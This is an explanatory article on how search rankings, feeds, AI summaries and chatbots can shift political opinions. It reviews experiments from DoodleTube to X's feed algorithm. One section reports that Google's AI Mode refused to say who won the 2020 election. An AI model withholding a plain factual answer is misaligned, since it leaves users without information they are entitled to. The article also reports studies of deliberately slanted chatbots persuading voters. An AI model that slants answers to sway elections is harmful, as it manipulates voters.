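DoodleTube was more like a search page than ordinary viewing on YouTube. The simulator had already filled in the query "Australian Prime Minister Election", and all 40 videos were about that election. Epstein and Flores cite a YouTube official who said in 2018 that recommendations account for 70% of the time people spend watching. Recommendations therefore reach widely, but most of them have nothing to do with candidates. The researchers concede that their findings apply only to people likely to come across election material on YouTube, and note that the most common searches on the site in 2023 were for a pop group and a video-game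 commentator.

They also cite a study, co-authored by Robertson, of how 859 Americans actually used YouTube. It found that extremist videos strongly attracted people who already had high levels of racial resentment, but it found no evidence that the videos converted people with moderate views. The study addresses a different question from whether a biased list could sway someone choosing between two unfamiliar politicians, but it is a reminder that real viewers choose much of what they watch.

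### Facebook and Instagram in order of time

In the best-known experiment on real feeds, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed a randomly chosen group of users the newest posts first from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept the normal ranking algorithm. They published the results in *Science* in July 2023, as part of a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and 17 outside academics. The samples were about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

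People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and liked and shared less, and some moved to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), people also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

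Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how extreme participants' views on issues were, what they knew about the election, or whether they took part in politics. They also found no significant effect on affective polarisation, the hostility people feel towards the other party.

This is good evidence that three months without the algorithm did not make Americans less polarised, but it is weak evidence about SEME. Guess and colleagues changed a great deal about the feed but barely changed the balance between the two sides. The algorithmic feed contained 53.7% like-minded content and 20.7% from sources on the other side, compared with 48.1% and 18.7% in the chronological feed. The ratio of like-minded to opposing content was therefore about 2.6 to 1 in both feeds.

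Another experiment in the same project did alter that balance. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting exposure to like-minded sources by about a third over the same three months had no measurable effect on eight preregistered measures of attitudes. That result is harder to dismiss, but the replacement posts came largely from sources with no clear side, so participants saw fewer like-minded posts without seeing much more from their opponents. And because Democrats lost left-leaning posts while Republicans lost right-leaning ones, the change did not favour either party's candidate overall.

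### Meta's emergency changes

Researchers disputed what the control group in the chronological experiment had seen. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Meta called these changes "break-glass" measures and designed them to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud, so the control group's feed differed somewhat from Facebook's normal one.

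Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that began on election day and ended the following March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures account for a 24% fall in the algorithmic feed and did not affect the other, the ordinary algorithm would have lowered the share by only about 22%:

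1 − (1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.22.

Even this correction is probably too large, because the period of lower exposure covered only about seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. The two teams also used different measures. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with at least two reports against them. So the ordinary algorithm probably showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but the published figure overstates the difference.

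The criticism matters less for the finding on attitudes. Guess and colleagues had warned that their results might differ with another ranking system, and nobody has shown that the emergency measures hid an effect on polarisation. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made safer, so we cannot infer from it what the usual algorithm would have done. Bagchi and colleagues also noted that a company could improve its ranking while it knows researchers are watching. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

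### Moving hostile posts on X

Researchers have since found ways to experiment without a platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's X feed and rearranged it within about three seconds. *Science* published the research in 2025 under a new title.

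The extension sent each political post to a language model, which checked it for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Before the researchers changed the feeds, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 people completed the experiment. All called themselves Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to be about politics or social issues. After three days with their usual feeds, some participants spent a week with hostile posts moved far down. For others, the researchers added hostile posts that matched their politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each version had its own control group.

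| Change to the feed | People | Hostile posts seen, compared with control | Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| Hostile posts moved up | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Participants gave these ratings in a survey after the week ended. The effects are small, and both intervals come close to zero, but participants in the two parallel experiments shifted in the directions the researchers had expected. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. They did not test whether the changes lasted, though the comparison makes them sound durable. People reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling through the calmer feed, but the survey afterwards showed no significant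 difference in emotions.

Few participants understood what the researchers were doing. About 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that nobody had made. Participants were therefore probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This experiment tested ranking more directly than the chronological feed experiment did, because it moved posts according to their content. The result depended on which posts participants saw, since most would have had to scroll a long way to reach the demoted ones. The experiment shows that re-ranking a real feed can alter political feelings within a week. But neither version of the feed favoured a candidate, and Piccardi and colleagues did not try to change anyone's vote.

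### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) come closer to Epstein and Robertson's question in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, because they studied a real ranking that leaned one way. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two settings, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The experiment did not depend on X, so the researchers mostly had to rely on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the setting. About 85% said they had.

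Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. So the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Change in points | Change in points when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that were typically Republican | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
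| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off had no significant effect. To avoid selecting only the questions whose answers changed most, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations when they switched the algorithm on. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, which allows comparison of effects measured on different scales.) Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation.

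The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by 0.12. The published p-value suggests the true change was between a fall of about 0.03 and a rise of about 0.06.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people began following while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts from conservative activists, and some people followed those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the activists' posts keep appearing after someone turns the algorithm off. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

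This could also explain the result on Facebook. People there had used the algorithm for years before Guess and colleagues turned it off, and it might already have influenced whom they followed. Gauthier and colleagues did not test this plausible explanation on Facebook. They also did not randomly assign which feed people had used before the experiment. People who had chosen the chronological setting were slightly older, more likely to have a degree, and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after reweighting for such characteristics, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

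The slant was much milder than in the 2015 lists. Conservative posts made up 34.2% of political posts in the algorithmic feed and 31.3% in the chronological one. The algorithm also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%, so some of its influence may have come from replacing journalists with activists rather than from favouring the right.

### Why the results differ

Researchers who reorder real feeds have mostly tried to reduce political hostility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes an experiment that tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users during the 2024 campaign. Four were meant to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Epstein and Flores deliberately slanted the rankings on DoodleTube towards one candidate. None of the field experiments discussed here did this, for obvious ethical reasons, so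 a null result in the field is not a failed replication of a simulated experiment.

The field experiments also had different results, which make more sense given the content each one changed. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw, and feelings towards the other party changed. X's algorithm changed how much conservative content people saw, and opinions on issues changed but party loyalty did not. Guess and colleagues changed many things at once, some of which could have had opposite effects. For example, more untrustworthy content might make people angrier, while less uncivil content might make them calmer.

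Participants' existing loyalties probably matter just as much. Facebook users in the autumn of 2020 had lived with Trump as president for nearly four years, and most must have known how they would vote. "Attitudes are very sticky," said Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers on the Facebook experiments, in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. He added that boosting certain content might have a stronger effect than reducing it. The results on X suggest he may be right, since turning on the algorithm changed opinions, while turning it off did not. Epstein and Flores, by contrast, excluded everyone who knew much about the candidates, and they expect little or no effect on people with strong opinions.

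The simulations were also more likely to find an effect because they measured responses sooner. DoodleTube's users answered as soon as they stopped watching. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which surveyed Twitter users about their feelings after each post, also found an effect. Posts chosen by the engagement algorithm left people with a worse view of the other party than posts from a chronological timeline did. Guess and colleagues, who found no effect, measured the same kind of feeling between two weeks and three months after their experiment began.

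Small effects on individuals might still add up across a society. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham calculates that the Meta experiments rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. Hostility between American partisans has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. But the experiments lasted only weeks, and they changed a person's feed without changing those of friends and family. Cunningham, a former Facebook economist, guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments can measure. That would allow for an effect of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between a quarter and just over half of the growth. He doubts that social media caused most of the growth, partly because polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed.

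Platforms may also influence what people write, since users learn which posts get attention. An experiment that re-ranks the feeds of a few thousand people cannot detect this, because everyone else keeps writing for the old algorithm.

### Comparing the simulated and real effects

The DoodleTube effect was about 0.7 standard deviations on the scale of voting preferences. The effect of X's algorithm on political opinions was 0.12, roughly a sixth as large, even though it was measured after seven weeks rather than 15 minutes. Persuasion rates were also lower on X. Switching the algorithm on persuaded about 7% of people who would not otherwise have thought the investigations into Trump unacceptable, and about 11% of those who would not otherwise have had a negative view of Ukraine's president. In the online experiment with Gillard and Abbott, the rates were 35% and 40%.

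The results from X are much closer to those from India in 2014, where the rough persuasion rate was 5.4%. The Indian gains of 0.16 to 0.33 points on the 11-point scale would be 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations if answers there varied about as much as in the DoodleTube experiment. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Indian lists were far more slanted than X's feed and participants saw them for far less time. But participants in both experiments already knew the politicians and issues, and the effects in both were a few percentage points.

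The feed experiments therefore support the idea that ranking can influence political opinions outside a laboratory, but they are also evidence against using a VMP of 37% or 51.5% to predict how ranking would affect voters in a familiar national contest. Expressed in the same way as a VMP, the 5.5-point change in opinion on the Trump investigations would be 28%.

There is less evidence on candidates themselves. Another part of the Meta project removed political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on turnout or on how favourably people viewed the candidates. But most of those advertisements targeted a party's own supporters, so removing them was a poor test of persuasion. The project also paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. According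 to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

These findings don't establish an upper limit on how far a company could move opinions if it slanted a real feed as heavily as Epstein and Flores slanted theirs. Such a feed might well move opinions further than X's did in 2023. The slant would also be easier to notice, since a third of the people in DoodleTube's unmasked bias groups apparently noticed the bias, and users who found the feed dull could leave for another app.

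The field evidence gives more reason to worry about how long an influence lasts. Epstein and Robertson could not say whether their effect outlasted the session, but on X, a few weeks of exposure changed which accounts people followed, and so what they would keep seeing. A search engine has no list of followed accounts, so a biased ranking would have to persuade people in some other lasting way or reach them again each time they searched.

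## When a search engine gives one answer instead of a list

Kadoodle, the mock search engine used in the 2015 experiments, showed six links per page, and participants had to open them to learn much about Gillard or Abbott. Google users now often see a written answer above the links, and many stop there. The experiments did not test that kind of page.

### Answer boxes and voice assistants

In 2014 Google began placing a box with a single answer, which it calls a featured snippet, above some of its results. The box usually holds a short passage from one web page, with a link. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* cites a 2017 study of 112 million queries in which 12.3% produced a featured snippet. When a snippet appeared, the first ordinary result got 19.6% of clicks instead of 26.0%.

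Some of these boxes were badly wrong. In 2017 one listed four American presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, although no president ever belonged to it. In June 2015, people who asked who would be the next president read that "Hillary Clinton is the next President of the United States", 17 months before she lost the election. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa read out one answer without the list of results that appeared beneath the boxes. By 2019 Americans had 157 million smart speakers at home.

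### The answer bot experiments of 2022

Epstein's institute tested both formats and published the results in June 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers wrote the answers in advance, so the experiments did not test AI-written answers.

The first experiment added a box to a biased list. Its 421 American participants used Kadoodle with an unmasked ranking that favoured either Gillard or Abbott, then chose between the two. About half also saw a box that bluntly supported the favoured candidate. One box stated that Gillard was "the better candidate" and quoted a web page on Abbott's bad language.

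The VMP, or growth in support for the favoured candidate, was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. These percentages imply that the favoured candidates' share of the vote rose by about 22 points without the box and 27 with it, but on the scale from −5 to +5 the shift was slightly smaller with the box (1.89 points against 1.96). The box had a clearer effect on reading, as people who saw it opened an average of 3.35 results, against 4.25 for those who did not.

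In the second experiment, the list alternated between the candidates and only the box was biased. Of 177 participants, 119 saw a box. The VMP was 38.6%, which the researchers called remarkable, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The published percentages correspond to a rise from 44 supporters of the favoured candidates (37%) to 61 (51%). Part of that gain may be drift towards an even split, as in San Diego, since Gillard's share also rose in the group without a box, from 41% to 52%.

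The paper illustrates the 38.6% with 100 undecided voters who start evenly divided and end up splitting about 69 to 30. In the experiment, the favoured candidates barely reached half. The significance test also seems to treat the VMP as a share of participants, as do the tests in the group's later studies.

The 11-point scale provides better evidence because the average answer started close to zero. That average moved 0.89 points towards the favoured candidate, a little under half the shift that the biased list alone produced in the first experiment. A few sentences at the top of the page probably influenced some people, though less than a one-sided list of 30 results did.

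In the third experiment, 1,138 Americans asked an imitation of Alexa called Dyslexa about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. They picked one, four or six questions from a list of ten and heard a spoken reply to each. In two versions, the second reply favoured the other candidate to mask the bias. The table covers the participants who heard biased answers. The supporter numbers are calculated from the published VMPs and test results.

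| Answers heard | People | Supporters of the favoured candidate | VMP | Shift in points | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 142 | 73 → 105 | 43.8% | 22.5 | 4.9% |
| Four | 153 | 79 → 126 | 59.5% | 30.7 | 23.5% |
| Four, one masked | 156 | 71 → 113 | 59.2% | 26.9 | 5.1% |
| Six | 145 | 76 → 126 | 65.8% | 34.5 | 40.7% |
| Six, one masked | 154 | 84 → 126 | 50.0% | 27.3 | 7.1% |

A single spoken answer shifted votes slightly more than the biased ranking in the 2015 online experiment, which shifted them by 18.6 points. Each additional answer had a smaller effect, as did each additional search in the group's later study of repeated exposure.

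But the Dyslexa experiment varied the slant of the answers, whereas the ranking experiments had changed only the order of the results. One group heard that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States and Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other group heard the same answer with the names swapped. An American who believed the answer had an obvious reason to prefer the candidate it favoured. The experiment shows that people who know nothing about two politicians will act on what they hear about them, which is less surprising than an effect of order alone.

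The researchers also concluded that people trust a single answer less when they notice bias, whereas people who noticed bias in a list had shifted more than others. The evidence is mixed. Among people who heard four unmasked answers, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 21.7% for those who noticed the bias and 75.0% for the rest. With six answers, the figures were 63.3% and 67.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the answer box experiment, the VMP among those who noticed was 12.5%, which represents a rise from eight people to nine.

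The paper uses the 38.6% figure to calculate that biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in an American presidential election. This assumes that 15 million undecided voters would all rely on such answers and would respond to presidential candidates as the participants responded to two Australians they had barely heard of.

### AI summaries and the clicks that remain

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that usually appear at the top of the results page. AI Mode, a separate conversational version of search, replies in full paragraphs and takes follow-up questions. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described the two as "one seamless search experience". Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini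 app, passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

How often a summary appears depends on the date and on who is searching. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found a summary on about 18% of searches. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found one on about 42% of searches in January and February 2026. The second study's participants were active desktop users recruited through a survey platform, so the sample may explain some of the difference, but summaries have very probably become much more common.

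| After a Google search, March 2025 | No summary | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 15% | 8% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | – | 1% |
| Ended the browsing session | 16% | 26% |

These figures from Chapekis and colleagues do not show that the summaries caused the drop in clicks, because summaries appear more often for certain kinds of query, such as full questions. The differences remained, though, after the researchers allowed for the form of the query and each person's habits. The researchers also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and Google may have shown some users a different page in March.

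The field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which hid the summaries from some users, showed that the summaries cause people to click on fewer ordinary results. Most participants did not recognise what had changed. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary. In a later account for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and reported that links inside the summaries received only about 8% of all clicks.

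The lost clicks came mostly from the first three results, and mostly when the summary was at the top of the page. In 2015, a biased ranking got most of its influence from those three positions. Someone who wanted to slant what searchers read about a candidate would now have more reason to focus on the summary than the first link.

### What happens to the ranking

A search engine that writes an answer still has to find pages and choose among them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes Google's AI summaries as a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches web pages and a language model then writes a summary from them. Google says the cited links come from "top web results", which suggests that a high position still helps a page get cited.

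In the imaginary race between Hart and Lowe, a model might write one paragraph from the top three of the six pages. If Hart's pages rank first, the model uses an editorial endorsing Hart, praise for Hart's budget and a comparison of the two programmes. If Lowe's pages rank first, it uses an editorial endorsing Lowe, praise for Lowe's school plan and the dates of the debates. A reader who saw the second order as a list could scroll down to the article on Hart's budget, but a reader who saw only the paragraph may never learn that the article exists.

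The model adds a second place where slant can enter. It could receive all six pages and still give Hart's budget three sentences and Lowe's school plan one. Outsiders can't easily separate ranking bias from slanted content, because both end up in the same text. The links offer limited help, since Chapekis and colleagues found in April 2025 that a desktop page highlighted at most three sources until the user asked for more, and a phone might show none.

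A single answer could also be better than a list. If the 2015 effect arose mostly because people opened pages favoring only one side, a fair summary of both sides would show hurried readers arguments they would otherwise have missed. That depends on the quality of the summary, which readers who open no pages have little chance to check.

### Experiments on AI answers and political attitudes

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had people research controversial topics with either conventional search or a conversational system built on a language model. People using the conversational system asked more one-sided questions, and a version whose answers matched their opinions made this worse. The user's wording can therefore slant an answer before the search engine selects any information.

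Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a more reassuring result in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, talking to a chatbot improved participants' ability to tell true political claims from false ones about as much as searching the internet. Their survey found that 13% of eligible British voters had used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 election. However, the trials measured knowledge, and a chatbot that gives voters only true facts can still favour a candidate by choosing mostly facts that help that candidate.

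Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with a deliberate political slant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot and asked them for opinions on little-known topics, such as a law on wildlife trafficking, and for decisions about a city's budget. People who talked to a slanted chatbot tended to move in its direction, even when that went against their own party. As in the search experiments, participants had no settled view on many of the topics.

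Two much larger studies appeared in December 2025. In *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which chatbots argued for a position on a political issue. The average conversation moved agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects were about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

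The American effects are close to what Epstein and Robertson found in India, where a favourable ranking moved the average answer by 1.6% to 3.3% of the length of the scale. Opinions of familiar candidates seem to be hard to shift by either method. The search experiments had no equivalent of the month-long follow-up, but that follow-up tested conversations with a chatbot set up to persuade people. The effect of a summary that people skim on the way to something else may fade faster.

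None of these studies compared the voting preferences of people shown a slanted AI summary with those of people shown a list of links with the same slant. That comparison would show whether replacing the list has made search more persuasive. The VMPs from the answer bot experiments are a poor substitute for running it with candidates whom voters know.

### Answers that change from day to day

Auditing a written answer is harder than auditing a list, partly because the answer may change. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They produced this set by writing 573 questions and varying each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat" or asking for an explanation.

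The answers drifted and sometimes changed abruptly. Some abrupt changes followed announced updates, and others had no known explanation. Most were mild, but they persisted across questions. Every model also changed its answers based on what users revealed about themselves, the Gemini models most of all. An auditor who asks one neutral question on one day may therefore miss the answers that partisan users get, or those that all users get a week later.

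Cen and colleagues did not measure whether any of this influenced voters. They also queried the models directly, sometimes with a search tool attached, so their results describe the models of 2024 better than the products people use for search today.

### The election winner that AI Mode would not name

A week before the 2026 midterm elections, American users found that Google's AI Mode did not answer when asked who won the 2020 presidential election. The first widely noticed screenshots appeared late on 27 October. Katz (2026) reported tests by TheWrap the next day in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*. AI Mode referred the reporter to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while the Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden.

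AI Mode answered the same question about other years. Screenshots in Bickerton's (2026) Newsweek article, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, show it naming Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. It did not claim Trump had won in 2020. When Molloy asked whether Biden had won that year, and separately whether Trump had, the response to each question was to look it up.

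The answer also depended on location. According to Molloy, Ars Technica got a direct answer when it connected through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. AI Mode named Biden as the winner for a Fast Company reporter in Britain, but stopped naming him when she routed her connection through the United States.

Google said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. It said "a technical gap with 2020" also affected the 2022 Senate races. By Wednesday evening, Molloy found AI Mode naming Biden again, and Bickerton reported that Newsweek got the same answer on Thursday morning.

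Google's explanation fits some of the evidence. One of the first screenshots showed AI Mode declining to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election. Molloy suggested that the checking step had failed and that AI Mode was built to refer people elsewhere when it could not check. But Google did not explain why users abroad got an answer. It may apply the check only in the United States, but outsiders cannot see the records needed to confirm this. They also cannot tell how long the fault had lasted before anyone posted about it, or how many people it affected.

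There is no evidence that the episode changed anyone's opinion, and most American adults already knew who had won. It matters for search because a single fault removed the answer completely. On a page of ten links, if one site had failed to name Biden, the other nine would still have named him.

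## Warnings, alternating results and legal duties

In the spring of 2015, while PNAS was still reviewing their first paper, Epstein and Robertson tested whether warnings on the results page could weaken SEME. They published the results in 2017 with David Lazer and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University.

### Three versions of the results page

The experiment used the British general election of 7 May 2015, in which the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, faced the Labour leader, Ed Miliband. In the nine days before the vote, Epstein and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 3,600 of them to three conditions of 1,200. In each condition, 400 people saw a ranking that favoured Cameron, 400 saw one that favoured Miliband, and 400 saw one that alternated between the two. About 86% of participants lived in the United States and 11% in India. They rated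 their familiarity with Cameron at 5.2 out of 10 and with Miliband at 2.8, so they knew these politicians better than the earlier American participants knew Gillard and Abbott.

The first condition had no warning. In the second, a banner with a caution symbol stated that the rankings were biased and named the candidate they favoured. The third kept this banner and added a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured. People with the alternating list saw a banner stating that the page did not appear to be biased.

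The table covers the 800 people in each condition who saw a biased ranking.

| Warning | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away | Net shift in points | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 29 | 19.1 | 39.0% |
| Banner | 120 | 32 | 11.0 | 22.1% |
| Banner and labels | 102 | 50 | 6.5 | 13.8% |

The banner removed about two-fifths of the shift, and the banner with labels removed about two-thirds. The banner's effect is far too large to be due to chance. The labels' extra benefit is less certain, because a calculation based on the number of people who switched suggests that chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 30.

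On the scale from −5 to +5, the two bias groups ended up 2.71 points apart without a warning, 1.70 with the banner and 0.75 with the labels. The last figure slightly overstates how well the labels worked, because the Cameron group in that condition happened to start 0.38 points closer to Miliband than the Miliband group did. Adjusted for starting positions, the rankings pushed the groups apart by 2.82, 1.78 and 1.13 points.

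More people switched away from the favoured candidate when they saw labels. Epstein and colleagues suggested that this might be reactance, a tendency to push back against an attempt at persuasion. The results for alternating lists suggest a simpler explanation, that the labels probably restored some ordinary changes of mind that the biased ranking had prevented. In the condition with labels, about 10% of people who saw an alternating list switched from Cameron to Miliband, and about 10% switched the other way, while only 6% of people who saw a biased list switched away from the favoured candidate.

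### What people read when they saw the labels

Without a warning, participants gave most of their clicks and reading time to the top results. With labels, they clicked more and read longer further down the list. Both measures rose noticeably at result 16, on the third page, where the labels changed from one candidate to the other. Some participants apparently looked for results favoring the other candidate once the labels showed where those results began.

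This fits the exposure explanation of SEME, and so do the candidates' ratings. In the group whose ranking favoured Cameron, the average impression of him fell by 0.35 points without a warning and by 1.06 points with labels. In the group whose ranking favoured Miliband, the average impression of him rose by 0.07 points without a warning and fell by 0.82 points with labels. A favourable ranking normally keeps readers from seeing criticism of a politician, and the labels seem to have led them to it.

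The banner is harder to explain, because it weakened the effect without significantly changing what people read. They may have read the same articles but trusted them less. The researchers could also have missed a change in reading, since they compared averages for the 30 results and not each person's behaviour.

Some participants may also have resisted the ranking because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The banner named the favoured candidate and presented the bias as a problem, which nothing in the earlier experiments had done. Nobody knows how much of the reduction came from this motive, but it is a reason to expect warnings to help somewhat less outside an experiment.

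### Noticing the bias without a warning

By the researchers' usual measure, 8.1% of people noticed the bias when they had no warning, 21.5% when they saw the banner and 23.4% when they also saw labels. The last two figures show a weakness in the measure, which counted fewer than a quarter of people as aware of the bias even though everyone with a biased list in those conditions had a message about it at the top of the page. Some may have overlooked the banner, but many must have read it without complaining about bias in the words the researchers were looking for.

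Among people who saw no warning, the VMP was 67.9% for those who noticed the bias and 36.8% for those who didn't. The published interval implies that only 28 of the people who noticed chose the favoured candidate at first, and that 47 chose him afterwards. With a VMP of 36.8%, about 38 would have chosen him afterwards, so the difference between the groups depends on roughly nine people.

The pattern disappeared when participants saw a warning. With the banner, the VMP was 16.7% among those who noticed the bias and 23.6% among the rest, and with labels the figures were 15.9% and 13.3%. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Epstein and colleagues suggested that people who spot a lopsided list on their own may take it as a sign that one candidate really is better, whereas people who see a warning learn that something is wrong. That is plausible, but people who notice bias unprompted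 may also differ from those who notice it because of a banner. The safest practical conclusion is that voters need a warning, and that companies can't rely on voters to protect themselves by noticing bias.

### Warnings outside the experiment

The researchers wrote the warnings and knew they were true because they had built the rankings. For real searches, they proposed a browser extension that would automatically judge the slant of each result and add labels without the search company's help. They acknowledged that labelling whole news outlets would be easier but less precise, a trade-off auditors also face.

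A false warning that a fair list favoured Miliband might move votes towards Cameron, which would give whoever controlled the banner a new way to influence the election. The experiment did not test false warnings. An extension would also reach only people who chose to install it, and they are probably more suspicious of search engines than the average undecided voter.

The wording of a warning matters too. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of vaccination searches in which a general warning about misleading information had little effect on people's knowledge or attitudes unless it came with clear facts. Their own experiment did not establish how long a warning keeps working, because participants saw it during only one search. People who see the same banner every day may stop reading it.

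### The evidence for alternating results

Epstein and colleagues concluded that only alternating the results eliminated the search engine manipulation effect (SEME) completely. In *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2016) called this an equal-time rule and suggested that search companies could adopt it voluntarily or governments could require it.

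In the neutral control group, 400 people saw an alternating list without a warning. Of these, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, a net gain for Miliband of 13 votes, or 3.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a net gain at least that large for either candidate about one time in six.

Alternating the results was a weaker test than it may seem, because a list that favours neither side prevents SEME almost by definition. VMP also had to be redefined for this group, since there was no favoured candidate, and the researchers used the growth in Miliband's support. The result does show that alternation left no large advantage for the candidate listed first. On the researchers' measure of ranking bias, the alternating list tilted slightly towards Cameron, scoring −0.39 compared with −2.86 for the list that favoured him, but the net movement was towards Miliband.

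Almost a quarter of the people who saw a list with alternating results still changed their vote. Readers respond to what the pages contain, which is presumably what anyone would want from a fair list.

One candidate still has to come first, where results get the most clicks. A search engine could choose that candidate at random for each search, much as California uses a lottery to order the names on its ballots.

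### Who would rate the pages, and for which candidates

The researchers alternated only pages that clearly favoured one candidate. A real search also returns many pages that favour neither, such as a list of debate dates in an imaginary race between Hart and Lowe. A strict rule for alternating results would have to specify where to rank these neutral pages, and an even-handed comparison of the two programmes might deserve first place.

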